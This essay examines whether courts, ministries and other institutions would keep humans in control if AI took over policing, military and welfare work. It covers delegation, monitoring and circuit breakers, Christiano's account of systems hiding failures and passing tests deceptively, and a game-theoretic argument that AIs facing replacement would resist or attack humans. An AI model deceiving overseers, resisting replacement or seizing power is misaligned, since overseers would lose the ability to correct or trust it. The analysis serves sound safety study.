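# Would strong institutions keep humans in control of AI if police, military and administrative work were handed to machines?

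## What institutions do and what it means to delegate their work to AI

Modern states act through institutions, which are lasting sets of rules, offices and organisations, such as a court system, an army or a tax agency. So far people have done most of the work inside them, but artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing part of it. This includes work in the state's core functions, meaning here policing, military force and public administration (including courts, tax and welfare). Some people expect strong institutions to keep humans in charge however much of this work machines take over. Others think institutions protect people largely because people staff them.

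Suppose that, some years from now, a country uses one AI system to decide who receives disability benefit and how much, and another to dispatch police patrols. Software flies the air force's drones and picks their routes and, within limits set by the defence ministry, their targets. The constitution has not changed, so ministers can still rewrite the benefit rules, judges can strike down a decision, and voters can remove the government. Do humans control this state?

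On paper, every minister and judge in the example still has control. They have formal control, which is the legal right to decide, overrule or dismiss. Effective control is the practical ability to understand what is happening, change it and have the change carried out. Suppose the welfare minister suspects that the system refuses too many people with mental illness. She has to find out whether this is true, but her figures come from the system itself. She needs staff who can alter its rules to do what she intends, but the department let its last caseworkers go four years ago. Then the payments have to change. Any of these steps can fail while she keeps full formal control.

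Economists drew nearly the same line in the 1990s with no machines in view. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and modelled how a boss can hold one without the other. In the model the boss learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who knows the options picks her favourite. A boss who does not know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice would probably be worse. Before the cost of finding out, her expected gain is

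E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

where B is the value to her of her favourite option and α, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the share of that value she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes through instead. Put the benefit office into the formula. Officials look properly into one case in twenty (E = 0.05), and the system always has a proposal (e = 1). The system then settles 95% of cases, although officials may overrule it in every one. If α is 0.98, they lose about 2% of what they could have had. If α is 0.5, they lose nearly half.

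In this model, an uninformed boss who approves without looking is acting sensibly, not being lazy or deceived. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that make this more common. Benefit offices are overloaded, and police dispatch rooms handle urgent calls. α is the weak point in applying the model to AI, because a manager can guess what a human subordinate wants, such as an easier job or a promotion, but AI is less predictable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of research on AI risks, acknowledges that developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce.

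Loss of control has no agreed definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) noted that the European wording leaves open whether control can be regained, and proposed grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. Their scale runs from minor "deviation" through "bounded" loss, which people can contain at great cost, to "strict" loss, which ends in extinction. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too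 uncertain to place on the scale.

That omission matters here because the example is about disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people instead of the machine. It defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall one. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Control also always belongs to somebody at some level, so the minister may have lost control of the benefit programme while parliament still controls the budget.

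For a whole state, loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "accumulated delegation" as one route to permanent disempowerment, but only where people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Dependence alone or a temporary handover does not meet this condition. A minister who cannot fix her benefit system this year has lost effective control of one programme, but a court, a rival ministry or an election may still correct it.

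### The steps from advice to unreviewed decisions

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle, even if a person still signs it off. Engineers have ranked degrees of delegation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Four levels are enough to describe delegation in a government office.

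| Step | In the benefit office | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system summarises the file; an official weighs it and decides | No decision |
| Recommendation, usually accepted | The system proposes a refusal; an official must sign, and nearly always does | No decision, and a growing backlog |
| Decision with a human veto | The refusal goes out after two days unless an official stops it | The refusal stands |
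| Decision nobody reviews | The refusal goes out at once; staff see monthly totals | The refusal stands, and no official has heard of the case |

The main procedural change comes when a veto replaces human approval. Until then, there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each machine decision before it takes effect. With a veto, the decision takes effect unless someone stops it, so an overworked or absent official lets it through. Two days may be ample time to stop a letter, but a drone operator may have only seconds to use a veto.

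In practice the ability to intervene often weakens one step earlier, when officials stop forming a view of their own. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Aghion and Tirole's model gives another. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered one such case, about whether a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was merely information for a bank or already an automated decision about the borrower. The bank made the loan decision, but a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so the court treated the score itself as the decision, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. The same reasoning applies easily to a caseworker who signs 98 of every 100 refusals that the software proposes.

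Once nobody reviews individual decisions, people can intervene only in the system as a whole, by changing its rules or switching it off. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar narrowing for AI agents, programs that take actions as well as answer questions, and sorts them by the role left to the user. A user who is a "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any time. A "consultant" may have no way to do so and has to ask the agent for changes, and an "observer", at the far end, mostly watches. Even where people can still switch a system off, that option may be of little use if half a million households depend on next week's payments and no one remembers how to process them by hand.

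In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments delegate partly because a system that optimises a stated objective looks more impartial than an official with opinions, and that this impression is strongest in matters too complex for anyone to check. Sahoo does not measure this effect. Feng and colleagues point out that more capable systems need not be more autonomous, because autonomy is a separate design choice. Developers can build a very capable agent that must ask before every action, but it is unclear whether governments would accept the delay.

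### Three dangers

Suppose a court orders the benefit system to restore payments to ten thousand people, and a year later most of them still haven't been paid. At least three quite different things could explain this.

The system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it may falsely report that it has complied. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for this active form of loss of control: AI systems need the capability to undermine humans, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Delegation provides the opportunity. Stix and colleagues call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and permissions that only a trigger is needed for humans to lose control. In their view, that trigger could be an ordinary malfunction rather than misalignment.

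An AI system can work perfectly but obey people who have no right to control it. For example, an interior minister's circle might hold the access codes and tell the system to ignore the courts. This could allow an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. Humans would still be in control of the country, but their control would be illegitimate.

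Humans can also lose control without anyone intending it. A department might ask an AI system for a smaller backlog and fewer successful appeals. The system finds ways to deliver both, and every official who looks at the figures is satisfied. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases like this, when over-reliance on AI undermines human control. Gradual disempowerment is the same process across a whole society. People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden seizure of power.

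These cases look identical to the claimant, but they need mostly different remedies. Better alignment would deal with the lying system, but it might make the minister's coup easier, since a perfectly obedient police force obeys whoever commands it. It would also do little about a badly chosen target that everyone had approved.

### Where the worry comes from

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried about machines escaping human control. The version of this worry that concerns institutions owes much to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. Christiano described a slower failure in two parts, and thought the usual picture of a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong.

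Machine learning excels at goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, and helps much less with goals such as actually preventing crime. A police force that relied on it would reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people would notice and fix the measures. As the system grew more complex, they would need machines to make the fixes, and those machines would also pursue goals that are easy to measure. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

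The other part of Christiano's essay is about selection. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because performing well is how it gains influence, and testers who reward systems for seeming harmless may end up selecting for the appearance of harmlessness. Christiano said he did not know how often such systems would arise. If they were common, they might behave well until a war or a cyberattack made recovery impossible, and then fail together. The essay also describes a version without any visible catastrophe, in which police forces, bureaucracies and armies become more automated until leaders find that they have "nominal authority" and no control. Generals issue an order and nothing happens, and the panicked response may run into the same problem.

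Carl Shulman, commenting under the essay, complained that its mild language obscured the prospect of robot armies. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example but stood by his example of an order being ignored. Shulman's other objection seems more interesting. He doubted that the slow middle stage could last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would then lose nearly everything. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

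In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues also described a slow decline, but one that did not require machines to scheme. They argued that institutions could drift away from human interests even if each AI system did its job as asked, because the institutions would no longer depend on people. They also published the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, which moved it from internet essays into the academic literature.

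How urgent this is depends on what AI agents can do, and published assessments go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found that agents still lost track of long tasks, though the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As of December, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Evidence on how agents behave is even more out of date. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, looking for properties such as strategic deception and self-replication. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible" because there are signs of it, but they come mostly from artificial tests. This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the odds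 of losing control. The studies leaned towards models not understanding their own situation, whereas the February report found that leading models regularly recognised when they were being tested. The review also excluded passive and delegated routes to loss of control, so it is relevant to misaligned AI but hardly at all to drift.

The question can be divided into four smaller ones that evidence can help answer. The first is whether governments will delegate this far. Budgets, contracts and the conduct of recent wars give some indication, and if governments use AI only for advice, the other questions matter much less. The second is whether supervisors keep effective control of work they have handed over, for which there is evidence from experiments and administrative scandals. The third is whether human staffing protects people, as those who fear drift believe. The evidence for this is historical,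 and it has to include the soldiers and officials who carried out terrible orders as well as those who refused. The fourth is whether a country can reverse a mistake of this kind, which requires noticing it in time and still having people who know how to do the work.

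## The case that existing institutions will keep humans in charge

Whether governments will delegate this far depends partly on how quickly organisations take up new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of working life and stayed under human direction. They expect the same of AI. They also argue that people should work to make this happen, and in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Their view is therefore not a promise that institutions will keep humans in charge whatever people do.

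### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages of AI progress that people usually treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use a product, and the product's spread may require new laws, jobs and habits. A sudden advance in methods does little to speed up the later stages. Electricity barely affected measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners had replaced their steam engines with electric power but changed nothing else. The gains came when they rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

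On this account, adoption is slowest where errors have serious consequences. A related earlier paper listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple regression, a decades-old statistical technique, and none used the methods behind current chatbots. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting that a doctor had spotted the sepsis.

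The list of fifty is less reassuring about the state. Public bodies let a formula influence decisions about crime and child protection, and were slow only to replace an old formula with a newer one. A judge who nearly always follows a crude model gives up as much of the decision as one who nearly always follows a sophisticated model. The crude model is at least easier to inspect, since anyone can read the weights in a small regression, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that agencies kept it for this reason.

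How fast people are adopting AI depends on what one counts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took up the same question a year after the essay, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that he disagreed with them about AI's dangers but accepted that it was changing the labour market slowly. Economic growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

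Two months later Narayanan (2026), in the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the last stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, had not really started even in software engineering. His team had tested models released over about 24 months and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Their measure of reliability includes doing the same thing each time, coping with small changes and failing in ways that people can repair. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them, and the benchmarks his team examined did not distinguish the two. He concluded that for now an AI agent cannot at once be general-purpose, automated and used where the stakes are high, though any two of the three are possible.

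That rule allows more delegation than it first appears to. The benefit system in the earlier example does one job, so it could be both automated and high-stakes without breaking the rule. Reliability may also improve, as Narayanan hopes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (May 2026) criticised Google in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* for publishing too little for anyone to check its claim, but they still saw "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no human help.

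### Why firms might stay careful

Firms race to cut safety when the harm from accidents falls on others, as American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners did. Passengers could not easily judge whether a steamboat's boiler would hold, so a careful operator spent more and got nothing in return. Regulation ends the race by making firms bear the consequences of poor safety, through inspections, liability for damage, or labels that let buyers see which products are safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to work for AI too. They think companies will do much of the safety work without being required to, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

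"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as its main modern example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, was open about safety and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence, and it was about to close when the essay came out in April 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, often accused of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, though the essay leaves open how much this would cost the company. In the essay's view, safety helped cause success in this industry and did not merely accompany it.

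Later events only partly fit the comparison. During 2025 Uber was selling rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, which supports the argument. But Tesla started a paid robotaxi service in Austin that June, at first with an employee in each car, so the market had not driven out the firm with the more doubtful safety record. Four companies are also a tiny sample. Waymo had been developing self-driving cars the longest, and with Google's money it could be patient. The decisive pressure on Cruise came from a regulator that did not own the cars.

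Narayanan and Kapoor give a counter-example to their own argument. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on it more heavily, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the harms. They attribute this largely to the difficulty of tracing harm to its cause. A car crash has a known time, place and manufacturer, whereas researchers still dispute what a social media feed does to people. The harm from wrongly refused disability claims seems similarly hard to trace. A claimant may never learn that the refusal was a mistake, and ten thousand such refusals may appear only as a slight change in a monthly total.

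They also acknowledge that a deployer could be so large that its eventual failure would be little comfort, because it might cause civilisation to collapse. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device. A national government that runs its police, courts and welfare on one system would be at least as hard to let fail.

### Control without approving every decision

Once an organisation uses AI for serious work, somebody has to supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having a human approve every action throws away most of the benefit of automation. They say that either the reviewer ends up approving everything without proper checks, a claim that experiments on human review can test, or the organisation loses out to a rival with a less safe system. They are equally sceptical of trusting a well-aligned model with the safety decisions. They describe a range of methods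 between these extremes, mostly borrowed from engineering and computer security. The right-hand column below applies some of them to the benefit office.

| Method | What it does | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Tests the system before use and at intervals | Caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again each quarter |
| Monitoring | Alerts people when the system departs from expected behaviour | A manager hears the same day that refusals for mental illness have jumped |
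| Fail-safe | Falls back on a safe default after a malfunction | Existing payments continue |
| Circuit breaker | Stops the system when it crosses a set threshold | Refusals halt at twice the usual daily number |
| Least privilege | Limits access to what the task needs | The system can read medical files but cannot change the rules |
| Reversible actions | Let people undo what the system did | Staff can restore a payment within a day |

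Researchers have since proposed newer methods of control, such as systems that pass uncertain cases to a person, or simple, dependable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to minding machines. In his 2026 lecture, Narayanan compared the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the machine does the lifting.

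These methods would have helped the welfare minister who suspected that her system was refusing too many people. An audit would have given her independent figures, and reversible payments would have let her act on them. But such an audit needs people who can decide a disability claim unaided, and her department let the last of them go four years ago. Narayanan, drawing on his own research, describes a "dependence spiral" in which a person uses AI for a task they have not mastered and loses what little skill they had. His remedy is to master the task first, which is hard even for a professor. A department under orders to cut staff has even less reason to do it.

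The scheme also assumes that AI systems on their own will not be much more capable than people working with AI. If they are, an auditor may not understand what she is auditing. Narayanan and Kapoor think this unlikely and regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, and one that took its orders too literally would fail early. However, a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that leading models regularly recognise tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that if their view is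 wrong, it will probably be wrong as a whole.

By July 2026 Narayanan was stating his main condition plainly, which is that the framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that builds better AI. He also called the idea of AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned. He said that preventing it would take policy and politics and would be hard. In the 2025 essay, he and Kapoor had expected human control to come about more automatically, mostly through market forces.

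### When the state is both user and regulator

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. Their argument therefore doesn't cover one of the state's core functions, and probably the one where their reasoning about rivalry between countries would be weakest. They see no clear reason for countries to race each other into unsafe civilian uses, since accidents mostly hurt the country that has them, and they point out that nuclear power never produced an arms race as nuclear weapons did. This reasoning fits a badly run benefit system, but a general who fears that enemy drones will choose their targets faster does have a reason to race.

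The argument does cover policing and administration, but a welfare department has no competitors and will not go bankrupt. If it wrongly refuses ten thousand claims, it saves money and the claimants bear the loss. An independent regulator could take away Cruise's licence, but a government that runs a system and employs the people supervising it has much less reason to stop itself.

Other parts of the state can partly replace the market. Courts award damages, auditors publish reports, legislatures cut budgets and voters remove governments. Officials fear these consequences, and Narayanan and Kapoor count existing institutional controls among the layers of protection against a misaligned system. But such controls usually depend on someone noticing the harm and bringing a case or complaint, which can take years. Governments may also delegate the checking to AI. If a court uses AI to sort appeals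 and the audit office uses it to read the accounts, someone else has to supervise those systems, because relying on the court and the audit office to do it would be circular.

The claim about slow adoption holds fairly well for governments as well as firms. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026) also expected significant friction in getting AI models into use in government and the military. But politicians in a hurry can override that friction. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and Narayanan and Kapoor call many of the AI uses of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, dubious. They also worry that if agencies hold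 back too long, private companies may end up doing the government's basic work with less accountability.

Institutional friction also makes it slower to fix problems. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure had "hobbled" the American state. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which requires agencies to work together and legislatures to provide money. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. On this account, the institutions that are supposed to correct AI's mistakes are already struggling with ordinary policymaking.

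Slow adoption gives no protection against deliberate misuse either. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the same essay that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They are thinking of hackers and terrorists, but a minister's circle that already holds the access codes would not have to wait either. In 2025 they listed concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks that matter more than catastrophe if AI is normal technology. Their argument that humans will stay in charge of AI leaves open whether those humans will be elected.

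### Bureaucracy with AI in it

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give a different reason to expect people to remain part of institutions that use AI. They group AI with markets, bureaucracies and even democracy as a social technology, which they define as "a systematic means of reorganizing social relationships among human beings". A large language model connects its user to the many people who wrote the texts it learned from, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. With Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they have called it a category error to think of such models as self-motivated agents in the making. Farrell and Shalizi therefore deny that even artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

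Tim Sahay and Kate Mackenzie (2026) introduce the interview *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* by comparing social technologies to a "lossy JPG", a compressed image that has lost some detail. A price compresses what thousands of buyers want, and a case file compresses a claimant's life into a few pages. In summarising Farrell's work, they quote the observation that such representations "both depend on and go beyond" what individuals know and decide.

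This could be entirely right about what AI is without settling who controls it. Markets consist of people, but none of them is in control during a financial crash. Someone whose old forum posts went into a training set has no say over a benefit refusal. Farrell and Shalizi do not promise that people will stay in control. They date the "Singularity" of science fiction to the Industrial Revolution, stress how messy the last two centuries have been, and think it impossible to predict AI's consequences. If they are right that AI systems are not agents with goals of their own, there is less danger of a benefit system scheming, but the department could still gradually start refusing the wrong people, and the minister's friends could still misuse the access codes.

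Claimants and legislators need to be able to see what lies behind the compressed picture and challenge it. Nick Caputo, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins, thinks AI could help. He calls bureaucracy "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and argues that AI could improve these functions and make agencies "scrutable", or open to inspection. The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replied that this assumes the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used. If officials' incentives stay the same, they can use AI to write better-looking justifications for what they were going to do anyway.

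Broughel's example is American rulemaking. Under a 1946 law, federal agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant one. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change. Broughel thinks the process worked partly because a good comment took a lot of effort to write. Officials could infer from that effort that the writer had something at stake and probably something worth saying. AI lets anyone produce an expert-sounding comment with little effort. Agencies may then discount all comments, and people with real knowledge will stop writing them. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI. New York's attorney general concluded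 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, were fake.

In a reply published with Broughel's article, Caputo agreed that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he suggested that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to oversee agencies directly, and that this might create those incentives.

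Aghion and Tirole's model helps show where Caputo and Broughel disagree. If a legislature takes the boss's place, with the less favourable figures from the benefit office (E = 0.05, α = 0.5), it looks properly into one case in twenty and loses nearly half of what it could have had. If AI tools let it look properly into half the cases (E = 0.5), the loss falls to a quarter, before the cost of the tools. Caputo is in effect relying on that rise in E. Broughel objects that a legislator can read a file without finding out what the options are worth. She may read a thousand polished justifications and know no more than she did before, in which case E stays at 0.05. She would do better to interview refused claimants, or to have someone decide a sample of claims again from the original evidence, with or without AI.

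## The case that law and trade would protect humans even from powerful AIs

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI under control. Some other writers think that if people failed, even AI systems with their own aims and the ability to run a state would mostly obey the law, because secure property and enforceable contracts would help them achieve those aims.

The economist Robin Hanson stated the idea in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought law mattered more. He argued that people who have to move abroad look for a country that needs their skills, sells things cheaply and keeps theft in check, rather than choosing one by its answers to a values survey. Pensioners don't need a country that wants their skills, and Hanson thought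 humans would eventually be in the same position. If robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people, he argued, human savings would still buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compared this with the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems and all their successors would keep benign values. Hanson thought it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. A blog post replying to him, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, objected that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle do far more for them than one that merely traded with them. That seems right, but Hanson's point was about which approach people could achieve.

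Hanson's pensioners still own things, but they have already lost control. He is therefore claiming that humans would be safe, and he more or less concedes that they would not be in charge. His argument also offers little to people without savings, such as disability claimants, who do not own next month's payment and depend on whoever runs the state to keep making it.

### Why both sides would attack under present law

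Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, turned the idea into a formal model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The model covers AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan ahead and have goals that only partly match ours. It does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

Under current law, the company that made such a system owns it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and courts will back the company. Replacement would leave the system's own goals almost entirely unmet, so it has a reason to resist. Even limited resistance would make the state respond with full force, so the system has a reason to make sure humans can never retaliate. Humans can foresee this, so they have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein use "attack" for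 all of these actions, from a company retraining its model to an AI disabling a government. The payoffs they assign are below, with the AIs' first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

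Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect deletion. Salib and Goldstein also consider a right not to be deleted, which would still let humans put AIs to work for human ends. Suppose exploiting the AIs is worth 5,000 to humans, and this right shifts 1,500 of that to the AIs, leaving humans with 3,500. The AIs now prefer obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. But if exploiting the AIs is worth only 3,999, no such arrangement works, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to choose exploitation. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and the AIs would know it.

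### How small trades change the result

Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to attack each other. Salib explained why in *44* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP: "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?"

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary deals between humans and AIs instead, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. The AIs would need the right to make contracts, to own what they earn, and to sue anyone who damages them or their property. Corporations already have these rights. Suppose an honest sale gives each side a payoff of 3, and no sale gives each side 1. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0, so the temptation to cheat is strong enough that they never trade. A court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, which cuts the cheat's payoff from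 5 to 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

Each trade gains each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful surprise attack, but trade can continue while the attack happens only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

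This requires that neither side knows of a date when trade will end, since otherwise both would plan to attack shortly before it. It also leaves out the fact that people, and perhaps AIs, value a gain today more than the same gain later. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that allowing for this would in general only increase the number of trades needed, which is too optimistic, because if the sides discount the future enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Two sides that trade daily can discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but if they trade monthly, the limit is about 0.7% a year. Any chance that the arrangement will collapse has the same effect as impatience. The numbers are only illustrative, and a modern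 economy makes a vast number of trades every day, so this does not defeat the argument. But peace depends on how much trade is worth compared with conquest, and nobody knows that ratio.

Even when both sides would gain most from trade, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Each side therefore has to believe in the other's good intentions. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs the rights early, while humans could still force them to work, because giving up that advantage would show that humans were sincere.

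They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases, though, each side kept producing things, and neither had a cheap machine that could do the other's work.

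Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AIs did everything better. In their example, Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty, who is slower, $300 to do it. An AI with a better use for its scarce computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers. But this works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need. If it were short of energy, every worker would use up some of its scarcest resource, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also accept that rights would not restrain an AI so strong that it could attack without losing anything.

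### Property when human work is worthless

Guive Assadi's post *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, tries to make the case without relying on human labour. He asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could do it by constitutional amendment and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because seizing everything would destroy trust in property generally. Owners elsewhere would fear being next and stop investing. He gives the example of Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the government nationalised industry, took peasants' crops and abolished private trade, and the economy collapsed.

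AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if humans did no useful work and lived entirely off what they owned. Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because they expect everyone else to. He adds that AI property rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, because a company could recover the cost of training an AI that owned its wages only if the AI chose to pay. That may be so, but it would be a reason to make AIs loyal to the company, which might not be what the public wants.

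Assadi acknowledges that AIs could settle on a different arrangement. A single AI might become so superior that it needed nobody's trust. AIs might be so much better than people at making agreements that they kept property rights for themselves, or they might simply draw the line between AIs and humans. He puts the chance of a sudden leap, in which AI improves its own software, at 5–10%. Otherwise he expects AIs to join the economy gradually, in organisations that mix them with people, so there would be no obvious moment for the world to divide into AIs and humans. He argues that denying AIs rights would itself create that division, and compares such a denial to slavery in Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804 after the slave revolt succeeded.

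### A dominant AI that takes only part

Assadi's argument fails if one AI dominates. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that humans could still have some protection in that case. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. As long as a government can credibly punish theft, the AI will buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The threat of losing that production may lead the local AI to take only a share of what people produce.

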